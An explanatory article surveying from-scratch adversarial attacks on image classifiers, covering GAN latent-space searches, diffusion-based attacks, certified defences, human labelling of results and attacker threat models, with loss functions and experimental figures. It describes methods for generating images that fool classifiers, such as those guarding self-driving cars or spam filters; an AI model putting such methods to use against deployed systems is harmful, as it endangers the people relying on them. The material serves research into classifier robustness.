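# Unconstrained adversarial attacks on image classifiers: misclassified images generated from scratch

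## What is an adversarial image made from scratch?

An adversarial image is a picture that people recognise easily but that an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into classes, puts in the wrong class. Researchers usually make one by slightly altering a photograph that the classifier gets right. A from-scratch attack starts without a photograph. The attacker uses a generative model, a program that produces new pictures, to make an image of one class (the intended class), and steers the process until the classifier outputs a different class.

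Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) proposed such attacks in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* and illustrated them with a traffic sign. Someone who wants to mislead a self-driving car can put stickers or graffiti on an existing stop sign, or manufacture a new one. The new sign could be smaller or use a different font, and it would not have to be a close copy of the old one, as long as people still read it as a stop sign.

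### Classifiers and perturbation attacks

A classifier takes an image as a list of numbers. A handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images, has 28 by 28 pixels and so 784 numbers; a colour photograph has three numbers for each pixel. The classifier, now almost always a neural network, uses a long formula with adjustable weights to turn these numbers into a score for each class. It outputs the class with the highest score, and people commonly read that score as its confidence. During training, a program goes through many labelled images and calculates how much a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error. These values make up the gradient, which the program uses to adjust the weights and reduce the error.

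An attacker can do the same calculation for the pixels and leave the weights alone. Write x for the original image, x′ for the altered one and f for the classifier. A perturbation attack looks for an x′ with

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x),

where ε is the perturbation budget and the double bars stand for some measure of size, often the largest change to any single number. A common budget is 8/255, which Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, set for the perturbation attacks that they discuss alongside their own from-scratch method. Under it, a pixel with a red value of 120 on the usual scale from 0 to 255 may end up anywhere between 112 and 128, and every other number in the image has the same leeway of eight levels up or down.

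Shifts of that size are hard to see, but their effects add up. If the classifier's score is close to linear in the pixel values, moving each of n values by ε in the harmful direction changes the score by roughly ε times n, and n is large. The fast gradient sign method takes one such step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and brings the image back within the budget whenever the total change exceeds it.

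The budget also lets researchers label the altered image without looking at it. Because the change is so small, they assume the image still has the original's label, which came with the dataset.

How the attacker finds the harmful direction depends on their access to the victim, the classifier under attack. A white-box attacker has the victim's architecture and weights and can compute gradients directly, while a black-box attacker has neither. *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) divides black-box attacks into query attacks and transfer attacks. In a query attack, the attacker sends many images to the victim and uses its outputs, which may be a full set of class probabilities or only the predicted label. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the image against a surrogate classifier whose weights they have, and hopes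 that the victim makes the same mistake.

### GANs and diffusion models

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator turns a latent vector, which is a list of random numbers, into an image. The discriminator scores how real each image looks, using a mix of real and generated images. As the discriminator gets better at separating the two, the generator has to produce more convincing images. "Adversarial" refers to this contest, not to attacks on classifiers. After training, the generator works alone and produces a new image from each new latent vector. Song and colleagues used a variant called AC-GAN, whose generator also takes a class label, so the user can specify a 3 or a female face. A third network, an auxiliary classifier, trains alongside the other two and penalises the generator for images that do not match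 the requested label.

A diffusion model produces images by removing noise. Training starts with a real image and adds a little random noise at each of many steps until only static remains. A neural network receives a noisy version and its step number, and learns to predict the noise in it. To make a new image, the model starts from pure static and repeatedly subtracts a small part of the predicted noise until a clean picture appears. The network can also take a class label or a written description to control what the picture shows. Stable Diffusion, a widely used public model, generates images from text in this way and denoises a compressed version of the image. Because generation takes many steps, an attacker can intervene at many points. Attackers usually use guidance, a term added at each step that pushes the picture towards a chosen property, which in an attack is that the victim classifier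 mislabels the picture.

### Two formal definitions

Song and colleagues define both kinds of adversarial image with the help of an oracle. Let I be the set of all digital images. The classifier f gives a label to every image in I, because it returns some class for any list of numbers of the right length. The oracle o gives the correct label, in practice the label that people would assign, and it does so only on a subset O, the images that look realistic to people and that they can label. Let T be a set of test images within O. The perturbation-based adversarial examples are then

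Aₚ = { x ∈ O : for some x′ ∈ T, ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) = o(x′) = o(x) ≠ f(x) }

and the unrestricted adversarial examples are

Aᵤ = { x ∈ O : o(x) ≠ f(x) }.

An image belongs to Aₚ if it is within the allowed distance of some test image that the classifier classifies correctly, people give both images the same label, and the classifier misclassifies the new one. An image belongs to Aᵤ if people can label it and the classifier disagrees with them. The definition of Aᵤ doesn't involve an original image or a distance.

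Every member of Aₚ is also a member of Aᵤ, because Aᵤ requires only that x be in O and that o(x) ≠ f(x), and Aₚ requires both. Aᵤ is the larger set if at least one of its images lies further than ε from every correctly classified test image. Song and colleagues therefore call their notion a strict generalisation of the older one.

In Aₚ the researcher gets o(x) with almost no effort from the labelled neighbour x′. Aᵤ still uses the oracle but has no neighbour to supply its answer, and later definitions deal with this gap in different ways. Dai and colleagues drop the oracle. For a generator G, a latent vector z and a requested label y, they count an image x from G(z, y) as an unrestricted adversarial example whenever y ≠ f(x). Suppose the attacker requests a 3, the generator produces a clean 8, and the classifier correctly outputs 8. The image satisfies this formula, although Song and colleagues'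 definition excludes it. Dai and colleagues themselves warn that success rates do not reveal such label flips. Replacing o(x) with y would be harmless if the generator always returned a legitimate image of the requested class. Song and colleagues assume this when they derive their attack, then have people label the images because no real generator meets the assumption.

In *Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation*, Kollovieh, Gosch and colleagues (2023) keep an oracle but use it to check that the adversarial image has the same content as a clean image x. This suits edited photographs, but their method, ScoreAG, can also synthesise images from scratch, with no clean x to compare against. For these images, they rely on a generative model conditioned on the intended class to keep the content right.

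### Hard cases

Four kinds of image show what the unrestricted set includes and why an image can belong to it without having been made by a from-scratch attack.

| Image | In the unrestricted set Aᵤ? | Starting point | From-scratch attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph that the classifier gets wrong | Yes, if people can label it | The photograph, unaltered | No |
| Noise pattern classified with high confidence | No | Random pixels or patterns | No |
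| Photograph encoded into a diffusion model, edited there and decoded | Yes, if people still see the original class | The photograph | No |
| New picture sampled from noise | Yes, if people see the intended class | Random noise and a requested class | Yes |

An ordinary photograph that the classifier gets wrong is an adversarial example in Aᵤ, even though nobody generated it. It is normally not in Aₚ, because Aₚ requires a nearby test image that the classifier gets right. Collins, French and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*, use a budgeted set that contains every error within ε of a natural image, whether or not the classifier gets the natural image right. Their set therefore includes misclassified photographs, which they call natural adversarial samples, as perturbations of size zero. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, proposed a contest in which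 these photographs would count the same as any other errors. An attacker could submit any picture of a bird or a bicycle, including one found by trying likely photographs until the classifier got one wrong. The picture would win if all the human judges agreed on its class and the classifier confidently gave the other one. Ambiguous pictures were invalid, which amounts to a narrow reading of O.

The noise pattern, by contrast, is generated but has no human label. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, made "fooling images" by artificial evolution. Their program mutated images at random and kept, for each class, the image that the classifier had so far assigned the highest confidence. One version mutated pixels independently, which produced images like television static. The other mutated a small network that draws symmetrical and repeating patterns.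 On MNIST, the static version took fewer than 50 generations to produce unrecognisable images that the classifier labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence. ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, was harder. After 20,000 generations, the static images had a median confidence of only 21.59%, although 45 classes had an image with at least 99% confidence. The patterned images reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations. Nguyen and colleagues also tried to fix the MNIST classifier by retraining it with an extra class for fooling images. It learned to recognise the old fooling images, but evolution still produced new ones that fooled it, even after many rounds of retraining.

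The experiments used AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2012, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. Whether the images fit the definition still depends on their type. Static lies outside O, so it has no label o(x) for the classifier's output to differ from, and it is not in Aᵤ. Collins and colleagues define their oracle on every allowable input, so their version requires deciding which class a perfect human observer would assign to static, and that question seems to have no answer. The patterned images are less clear-cut. Nguyen and colleagues note that the "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" has red stitching on white. People who know the class can often see the resemblance, but people who don't would not name it, so whether the picture counts as labelable depends partly on how people are asked. In any case, a fooling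 image has no intended class, because its maker wanted a high score for a class such as "starfish" and did not set out to depict something else.

The third case causes the most confusion because researchers who work on it call it "unrestricted". Some diffusion samplers contain no randomness after the initial noise, so they can be run backwards. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, describe the standard procedure, DDIM inversion, as a way to map a clean image to its latent so that one can alter the latent and denoise again. DiffAttack, by Chen, Chen and colleagues, does this with Stable Diffusion. It takes a clean photograph part of the way back towards noise, adjusts the latent until the decoded image fools a surrogate classifier, and uses the model's internal attention maps to preserve the original layout. Chen and colleagues describe the attack as "a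 special kind of real image editing".

The Adversarial Content Attack (ACA), from *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023), works the same way. It limits how far the latent may move, and its objective penalises distance from the clean photograph. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) also inverts a clean photograph, but it chooses each adjustment by querying the victim for its class probabilities and needs no surrogate. All of these works start from an original image, and they use "unrestricted" to mean only that no norm limits the change to the pixels.

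An edit of this sort can be drastic. In an example from Kollovieh and colleagues, ScoreAG removes a small fish from a photograph of a tiger shark, and the classifier's output changes to hammerhead. The largest change to a single pixel value is 188 levels out of 255, while the common budget is eight, so the picture is far outside Aₚ at that budget. It is still an edited photograph, so a person can compare it with the original to check whether the shark has changed species.

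A picture sampled from noise has no original photograph to compare it with. AdvDiff, the method of Dai and colleagues, starts with random numbers and a requested class and generates a new picture. In their 2026 experiments with the query-based attack, Chen and colleagues included one competitor that works this way, NatADiff, and noted that its images have no clean reference. Without an original photograph, we can't measure how much the attack changed it, and the picture doesn't start with a human label.

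Some methods can either generate an image from scratch or alter an existing one. ScoreAG has a setting for each, and the setting for altering a photograph adds a guidance term that keeps the result close to the original. In *AdvDiffuser* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023), the reference image is optional. If the attacker supplies one, the program marks the region that matters most for the class and, at every denoising step, blends a suitably noisy copy of the original into that region. Without a reference, the marked region is empty and the program generates the image from noise alone. AdvDiffuser's success rates of close to 100% against leading robust classifiers come from experiments with reference images, so they do not measure its performance from scratch. Its from-scratch comparison with the older GAN attack used faces and a classifier with two classes, male and female.

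## How does a search inside a GAN find such an image?

Song and colleagues start from a trained GAN and never change its weights. They hold the requested class fixed, draw a random latent vector, and adjust it step by step until the victim classifier misclassifies the generated image.

### The search, step by step

The attacker first trains an AC-GAN on images of the relevant classes. Song and colleagues used every image in each dataset, including the test images, because they assumed an attacker could collect many images. The victim classifiers were trained only on the training images.

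Next, the attacker picks an intended class y, say 3. In a targeted attack they also pick a target class t, say 8, while in an untargeted attack any wrong class counts as success. They draw a starting vector z⁰ of m random numbers from a normal distribution and set z equal to it. In each round, the generator turns z and y into an image g(z, y), the victim scores the image, and the program computes a loss that is low when the attack is going well. The program then computes the gradient of this loss with respect to z, working back through the victim and the generator, and shifts z slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After 100 to 500 rounds, depending on the experiment, it checks the victim's prediction. If the prediction is t, the attacker keeps the image. Otherwise they draw a new z⁰ and start over.

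The loss is a weighted sum:

L = L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂

L₀ = −log f(t | g(z, y))

L₁ = (1/m) Σᵢ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − r, 0)

L₂ = −log c(y | g(z, y))

Here f(t | x) is the victim's confidence that image x belongs to class t, c(y | x) is the auxiliary classifier's confidence in class y, and the attacker sets the weights λ₁ and λ₂. The fooling term L₀ falls as the victim's confidence in the wrong class rises. For an untargeted attack, L₀ uses the wrong class in which the victim has the most confidence. The distance term L₁ adds no penalty when an entry of z moves by up to r, and averages any movement beyond that. The class term L₂ falls as the auxiliary classifier's confidence in the intended class rises.

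Song and colleagues include the distance term mainly to vary the images. Without it, the search might end at the same image every time for a given class. The term also keeps z near a vector whose image very probably shows class y, since a good generator produces the right class for most random vectors. The class term is based on a guess that the auxiliary classifier and the victim make largely unrelated mistakes, so that an image can fool the victim while the auxiliary classifier still labels it y.

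A small example with invented numbers shows how the terms interact. Suppose the latent vector has four entries, r is 0.1, and the search has moved from z⁰ = (0.50, −1.20, 0.30, 0.80) to z = (0.55, −1.00, 0.30, 0.65). The entries have moved by 0.05, 0.20, 0 and 0.15. Two of them exceed the free allowance, by 0.10 and 0.05, so L₁ = 0.15/4 = 0.0375. If the victim gives the class 8 a confidence of 0.20, L₀ is −log 0.20, or about 1.61. If the auxiliary classifier gives the class 3 a confidence of 0.90, L₂ is about 0.11. With λ₁ = 50 and λ₂ = 1, the total is

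L = 1.61 + 50 × 0.0375 + 0.11 ≈ 3.59.

Now take another vector, just as far from the start, whose picture really is an 8. The victim correctly gives 8 a confidence of 0.95, and the auxiliary classifier gives 3 only 0.02. The fooling term drops to 0.05, but the class term rises to 3.91 and the total to 5.84. The class term therefore gives this label flip a higher loss than the unfinished attack. If λ₂ were zero, the unfinished 3 would have a loss of 3.48 and the real 8 a loss of 1.93, so the search would move towards the label flip if it could reach it.

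Song and colleagues set λ₂ to 0 for every MNIST attack and to 100 for the house numbers and faces, according to their table of hyperparameters. The digit searches therefore relied only on the label fed to the generator and closeness to z⁰ to keep each image in its intended class. People labelled the images afterwards to check whether this had worked.

### Pixel noise and the linear argument

In an optional version of the attack, the program also adds a little noise to the generated picture. The final image is g(z, y) + a·tanh(τ), where τ contains one adjustable number per pixel value. The search adjusts τ and z together. Because tanh only outputs numbers between −1 and 1, the noise changes no pixel value by more than a. Song and colleagues set a to 0.03 for house numbers and faces. For MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, they set it to 0.3, which is a large limit for noise meant to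 leave the picture looking the same.

This version includes the ordinary perturbation attack as a special case, which replaces the generator with a list of the test images of class y, makes z a position in the list, keeps z fixed and sets λ₂ to zero. Only the pixel noise can then change to fool the victim classifier, much as in PGD.

Why should small moves in the latent vector be enough? Song and colleagues reuse the linear argument for perturbation attacks, with latent entries in place of pixels. Suppose the score that the victim gives to the generator's image is roughly linear in z:

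s(g(z, y)) ≈ w·z + b.

If the weights in w are around one in size, moving each of the m entries of z by r in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by about r times m. With 128 latent entries and r = 0.1, the change is about 12.8, which may well be enough to change the predicted class.

The calculation explains why the classifier's prediction changes, but it relies on the image's true class staying the same. For this step, Song and colleagues assume an ideal generator. For a real one, they argue, under what they call relatively strong assumptions, that when the classifier and generator disagree, the classifier is more likely to be wrong.

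### How people labelled the images

Song and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CelebA (celebrity faces, which they sorted into female and male). They avoided datasets with more ambiguous labels, such as small photographs of animals and vehicles, so that people could judge the results more easily.

The human labels came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. Five workers labeled each image, and the majority vote became its label. Each page showed ten images, each with a button for every class and an "N/A" button for images that looked illegitimate or belonged to no class. To test the procedure, Song and colleagues ran it on real MNIST digits, and 99.6% of the majority votes matched the correct label.

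The percentages that Song and colleagues report are valid success rates for finished images, which are easy to confuse with attack success rates. The attack success rate is the share of generated images that the victim does not assign to the intended class, and a computer can measure it without human judges. The valid success rate counts an image only if people also assign it to the intended class. Because the program restarts until the victim misclassifies an image, the victim had misclassified every image they kept, and their percentages are the share of these that people placed in the intended class. The calculation leaves out abandoned searches, so the rates don't measure how often the program had to restart.

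Certified defences come with a mathematical proof that no perturbation within a stated budget can change the classifier's answer on certain images. Song and colleagues attacked two MNIST classifiers with such defences, one by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang and the other by Kolter and Wong. With a budget of 0.1, the proofs limit any perturbation attack to a success rate of at most 35.0% on the first and 5.8% on the second. Song and colleagues generated 1,000 untargeted images for each digit, without pixel noise, and had overall success rates of 86.6% on the first and 88.8% on the second. They point out that the proofs remain correct, because the proofs cover only small changes to existing images.

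The attack was much less successful for the digit 1 than on average. When the intended class was 1, workers accepted only 48.3% of the images made against the Raghunathan classifier and 57.3% of those made against the Kolter and Wong classifier. The next lowest digit, 7, reached about 81% on both, and every other digit reached at least 85%. A 1 is little more than a single stroke, which may leave less room for change before people see another digit or no digit at all. The rates do not separate these two outcomes. An automatic check that compared the requested label with the certified classifier's output would have counted all the rejected images, about half of those intended as 1s, as successes.

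With a larger budget, PGD can also fool the certified classifiers most of the time, but people spot its images more often than the GAN's. Song and colleagues raised the budget to 0.31 for one certified classifier and 0.2 for the other, and PGD succeeded 86.0% and 83.5% of the time. They then showed people an adversarial image beside an unaltered one from the dataset and asked which was synthetic, a test where guessing would be right half the time. For the Raghunathan classifier, people spotted the PGD images 92.9% of the time and the GAN images 76.8% of the time. For the other classifier, the rates were 87.6% and 78.2%.

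Further experiments used adversarial training, a defence in which the classifier learns from attacked images with their correct labels. The attacks were targeted, with 100 images for each pair of intended and target classes.

| Victim, adversarially trained | Accuracy on ordinary images | PGD success | GAN search success | GAN search with pixel noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry network, MNIST | 98.4% | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
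| ResNet, SVHN | 96.3% | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| ResNet, CelebA | 97.3% | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

The PGD column shows that the defences worked against PGD, the attack they were built for. Song and colleagues warn that comparing PGD with the unconstrained attack isn't fair, because the PGD attacks were untargeted and could change each image only slightly. Pixel noise helped the unconstrained attack on house numbers, hurt it on faces and made no difference on MNIST.

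Pixel noise mattered more for transfer. Song and colleagues took the MNIST images made against the Madry network, removed those that the workers had rejected, and tested five other classifiers on the rest. Without noise, the classifiers got between 4.9% and 22.9% of the images wrong, compared with at most 4.2% of ordinary digits. With noise, the range was 15.1% to 37.0%. The Kolter and Wong classifier had the highest error rate. The noise could reach 0.3, three times the limit that its proof covers, so part of the increase may come from an ordinary perturbation attack applied to a generated digit.

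All five workers chose the same label for between 40% and 55% of the images, depending on the dataset, with CelebA at the upper end. This is a much weaker result than a reader would expect from the headline rates. In the contest that Brown and colleagues proposed, one dissenting judge was enough to disqualify a picture, so around half of these images would have failed. Some of the disagreement may be due to careless clicking. The 99.6% for real digits is also a majority figure, so we can't use it to judge how often all five workers agree on an ordinary 4.

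### Changing the generator

The idea of searching a GAN's latent space is slightly older than this attack. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2018), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, used it to alter existing inputs. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives their objective as

minimise ‖z − I(x)‖ subject to f(G(z)) ≠ f(x),

where x is the existing image and I is an extra network, the inverter, that maps it to a latent vector. The method needs no gradients from the victim, so it also works as a black-box attack. But its search begins at the code of a real image, and the from-scratch version begins at a random vector.

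Searching is slow because each new image needs its own run of many steps. The search also leaves the generator unchanged, no matter how the victim classifier changes. Two groups responded in 2019 by training the generator itself to produce misclassified images.

In *AT-GAN*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) train an ordinary generator, then retrain a copy of it with a two-part loss. The first part is low when the victim assigns the copy's image to the target class. The second measures the pixel distance between the copy's image and the original generator's image for the same latent vector and label, with a little random noise added. After training, the copy is meant to turn any latent vector into an adversarial image in a single pass. Generating 1,000 MNIST images took 0.2 seconds, not counting training time, compared with 1.8 seconds for PGD and at least two and a half minutes for the latent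 search.

Wang and colleagues also reran the latent search for comparison. On four MNIST classifiers adversarially trained with PGD, their own attack succeeded 90.0% to 99.7% of the time, and the latent search 44.5% to 87.8%. They calculated these rates from the classifiers' errors alone, without human labels, so the rates are not comparable with those Song and colleagues obtained from workers' labels. Wang and colleagues mark some of the sample images from both attacks as unrealistic.

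Wang and colleagues call their images "non-constrained" and claim that these form a larger set than unrestricted adversarial examples. The claim follows only from their narrower definition of unrestricted examples, which includes only images whose latent vector lies close to a random starting vector. Song and colleagues' original definition has no such limit. In one respect AT-GAN is more restrictive, since its distance term measures distance in pixels. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that when this term has an overwhelming weight, their objective resembles a perturbation attack, except that the image being perturbed is generated.

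*Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) criticises AT-GAN on this point, and for assuming that every image keeps its label. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues also retrain the generator, but they keep the discriminator running to judge realism, so an image may end up far from anything the original generator would have made. Ten images they chose for resembling the training set still differed from their nearest training image by 0.838 at some pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

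Making an image realistic can conflict with making it fool the classifier. Dunn and colleagues measured this conflict by comparing the gradients of the ordinary GAN loss and the attack loss, on a scale from 1 (same direction) to −1 (opposite directions). When they trained a generator from scratch on the sum of the two losses, the value drifted towards −1, which means that changes that improved one loss tended to worsen the other.

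They used three remedies. They trained the generator normally before starting the attack, which made the conflict much weaker. They then multiplied the two losses, after passing each through the function

s(l) = 1 + eˡ if l ≤ 0, and s(l) = 2 + l otherwise.

The function flattens out for negative values, so once an image fools the victim, fooling it more strongly brings little further reward. Finally, they applied this combined loss in about one training step out of ten, chosen at random, and used the ordinary GAN loss in the others. Without this restriction, nearly all the images soon fooled the victim, but they looked noticeably unrealistic, and their correct labels might have changed.

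Dunn and colleagues then had Mechanical Turk workers label images made against the Kolter and Wong classifier. In the untargeted attack, 80% of the images that fooled the classifier kept their intended class, which they consider roughly comparable to the 88.8% that Song and colleagues reported. As a baseline, they took an ordinary, unattacked GAN and collected the images that the classifier did not assign to the requested class. Workers assigned only 66% of these to the requested class, so people also disagreed with the requested label in about a third of the classifier's apparent errors.

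Adding the attack's images to the classifier's training data is less effective against the retrained generator than against the latent search, because the attacker can retrain the generator against the new classifier. Dunn and colleagues alternated between retraining the classifier and the generator for 30 rounds, and the generator still learned to fool the classifier with over 80% of its images. The same defence quickly stopped the latent search, whose generator stays fixed.

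### Finer control with StyleGAN

*Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) returned to searching with a fixed generator but used a better one, StyleGAN, which produces large, detailed images. Its inputs are style variables, which control the overall look, from camera angle and furniture in a bedroom down to colours and materials, and noise variables, which control small random details. The attacker generates a picture, then adjusts the style variables, the noise variables or both along the victim classifier's gradient until the classifier's answer changes. On LSUN, a large collection of scenes and objects, an untargeted attack needed on average about seven steps with style and about four with noise. The same program can also start from a real photograph.

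Poursaeed and colleagues object that in the older attack a small change in z can alter the image drastically or ruin it. This is hard to reconcile with the linear argument's assumption that the victim's score shifts while the image keeps its class. They also blame the poor image quality on requiring two classifiers to disagree. That criticism can apply only to the house numbers and faces, because the MNIST searches gave the auxiliary classifier no weight.

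Their human check had better results than any of the earlier ones. Three workers labelled each of 4,800 adversarial LSUN images, half made with style changes and half with noise changes, and 99.2% of the majority votes matched the intended class (98.7% for style and 99.7% for noise). Workers judged 74.7% of unattacked StyleGAN images to be real, compared with 74.3% of the noise-based attacks and 70.8% of the style-based ones, so the attack reduced realism only slightly.

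The study did not include faces, where the label is less certain. Poursaeed and colleagues used CelebA-HQ, a high-resolution version of CelebA, to attack a classifier that distinguishes women from men. They observed that some women's faces became more masculine and some men lost their beards. If the search changes the features people use to judge the class, the classifier's new answer may not be an error. Nobody measured how often people would have changed their answer too.

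### Trouble on ImageNet

Song and colleagues tested only small images from at most ten classes. ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, was a much harder test, and AC-GAN generates such images poorly. To compare the latent search with their diffusion attack on ImageNet, Dai and colleagues had to replace AC-GAN with two stronger generators, SAGAN and BigGAN.

The search fooled ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, in 96.8% of attacks with BigGAN and 99.3% with SAGAN. SAGAN produces much worse images than BigGAN even without an attack, so its higher success rate should make us suspicious of the statistic. If the requested class is "mushroom" and the image is a brown smear, the classifier will probably assign it to another class, and the smear will count as a success.

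Dai and colleagues attribute the poor pictures to how the search uses the GAN. During training, the generator receives only latent vectors drawn from a fixed random distribution. The attack pushes the vector towards whatever fools the victim classifier, which may make it unlike anything the generator has learned to handle. The latent vector is also short compared with the image, so each entry affects much of the picture, and a strong push can distort the image or turn it into the target class. Dai and colleagues show examples in which the attack was meant to produce a mushroom but produced the target class. As evidence of how often this happens, they report image-quality scores, which worsened under attack, rather than human labels. They were also promoting a rival method, so their account of the GAN attack's faults deserves some caution.

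Dunn and colleagues had similar trouble when they retrained BigGAN. In an untargeted attack, it fooled the classifier more than 99% of the time within 40 training steps. But targeted attacks typically took around 100 steps before more than a tenth of the images reached the target class, and image quality fell sharply in the process. They suspected that longer training would restore some of the realism. Their workers had labelled only MNIST digits, so no human checked the images behind the 99% figure.

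GAN images could still fool a classifier trained on ImageNet when the generator had an easier task. For two of their LSUN categories, cats and cars, Poursaeed and colleagues attacked an Inception-v3 network trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Human workers' labels generally matched the intended categories in that study, including for cats and cars. However, the workers only had to recognise a cat or a car, while the ImageNet classifier had to choose among much finer categories, including several kinds of cat.

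## What does an attacker gain and lose by dropping the perturbation budget?

Song and colleagues' GAN search fooled two certified classifiers most of the time without exposing an error in either proof. A robustness certificate covers only perturbations of an existing image within a set budget, so an attacker without that budget can generate images the certificate doesn't cover.

### What a certificate covers

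A robustness certificate guarantees, for a single input x, that f(x̃) = f(x) for every x̃ in a stated set around x, usually the ball ‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ r. The simplest kind relies on a limit to how fast the classifier's score can change. Suppose a two-class classifier chooses the class by the sign of a score s(x), and the score never changes by more than L times the distance moved. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) explains that the class then stays the same within a radius of |s(x)|/L. If the score is 0.6 and L is 2, an attacker has to move the input by at least 0.3 to change the class.

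Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, used a different method for ImageNet. Their smoothed classifier adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and outputs the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the most common answer has probability p₁ and the runner-up has probability p₂, the output cannot change within the radius

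r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is about 0.64. One of their classifiers had a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5. In other words, for 49% of the test images it gave the right answer and no change shorter than 0.5 could alter that answer. A change of that length could move a single colour value by half its range. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, it comes to about a third of one level out of 255 for each value.

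The accuracy in that figure depends on labels. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023) sets the certified radius to zero whenever the classifier gets x wrong, which requires knowing the correct class of x. For a test image, the dataset supplies that class. Suppose the smoothing procedure is instead run on a newly generated image of a 3 that the classifier takes for an 8. If the noisy copies are also mostly classified as 8, the formula gives a positive radius, and every image within that radius is indeed classified as an 8. The certificate establishes that the classification is stable, whether or not it is correct.

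To refute a certificate, an attacker would need an image inside a certified ball whose output differs from that of the image at the ball's centre. An attacker generating images from scratch has no reason to search there. Most certification covers the neighbourhood of one given input, and *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) notes that it is difficult to find useful guarantees for a complex network's whole input space. The certified classifiers that Song and colleagues attacked had a budget of 0.1 per pixel, while a new digit in different handwriting can easily differ from every test digit by 0.8 at some pixel. Adversarial training leaves the same gap and provides no proof, since the classifier is trained on altered copies of known images and nothing in the training requires it to do well elsewhere.

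Brown and colleagues tried to calculate what fraction of all possible images the perturbation balls cover. They took grey images of 229 by 229 pixels, allowed each pixel 32 of its 256 possible values, and multiplied the resulting fraction by the 40,152 images in an ImageNet test set. They give the covered fraction as about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁹⁴, but their own formula gives about 1 in 10⁴⁷³⁵⁴. Neither figure is a good measure of the danger, because nearly all possible images are static. The relevant figure is the fraction covered of the images people can label, and nobody knows how to count those images.

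### Which attackers need a budget?

Images outside the perturbation budget would matter less if real attackers had to keep their changes small. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) sorted attackers by what they are allowed to submit and looked for a real system to illustrate each kind.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
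|---|---|
| A given input with a change that people cannot detect | None found |
| A given input with any change that preserves its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped or refilmed to evade a copyright filter |
| Any input that seems ordinary to people | A disguise that gets a banned person past face-recognition cameras and guards |
| Any input with the required content | Spam images, malware |
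| Any input at all | A face shown to unlock a stolen phone |

A from-scratch attack belongs in the fourth row because the image must show a stop sign, but it can be any stop sign. Long before diffusion models existed, spammers composed advertisements as new images to get past filters, and recipients had no original to compare them with. Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling case in which the attacker needed a change to be undetectable. They add that perturbation research usually assumes the attacker is given a randomly chosen starting image, whereas many real attackers can choose their own.

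A classifier that fails against small changes will also fail against an attacker who may make changes of any size. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, therefore describe robustness within the budget as necessary but not sufficient. They point out that sharing a budget let researchers compare methods numerically, and they consider even this "toy" problem largely unsolved. The budget makes sense as a first test for a classifier, but it is a poor description of what an attacker will do.

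Without a budget, the attacker can also make unlimited attempts. A perturbation attack on a test set of 10,000 images can search only the 10,000 balls around those images, and most of them may contain no adversarial examples if the classifier is strong. An attacker generating images from scratch can draw another latent vector whenever a search fails. Even rare errors may be enough for a determined attacker. Gilmer and colleagues cite earlier work on an artificial dataset in which an adversary reliably found errors in a model whose test error rate was below one in a hundred million.

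### The label that came with the budget

In exchange for this freedom, the attacker can no longer assume that an altered image keeps its original label, an assumption Gilmer and colleagues call "label propagation" and which holds for small changes. Without the budget, automatic scoring becomes difficult. Some limit on content is unavoidable, because, as Rando and colleagues remark, replacing a cat with a dog is not an interesting attack on an image classifier. The norm served as a proxy for "still a cat", so without it, attackers and researchers alike need someone to check the images for label flips before using them.

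Even with a perturbation budget, an attacker can't always assume that an altered image keeps the original's label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for small changes that alter the human label but not the classifier's output. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but classifiers trained to ignore small changes still output 3. This is the reverse of an ordinary perturbation attack. The altered digit belongs to Song and colleagues' unrestricted set Aᵤ but not to Aₚ, which requires people to give the original and altered images the same label.

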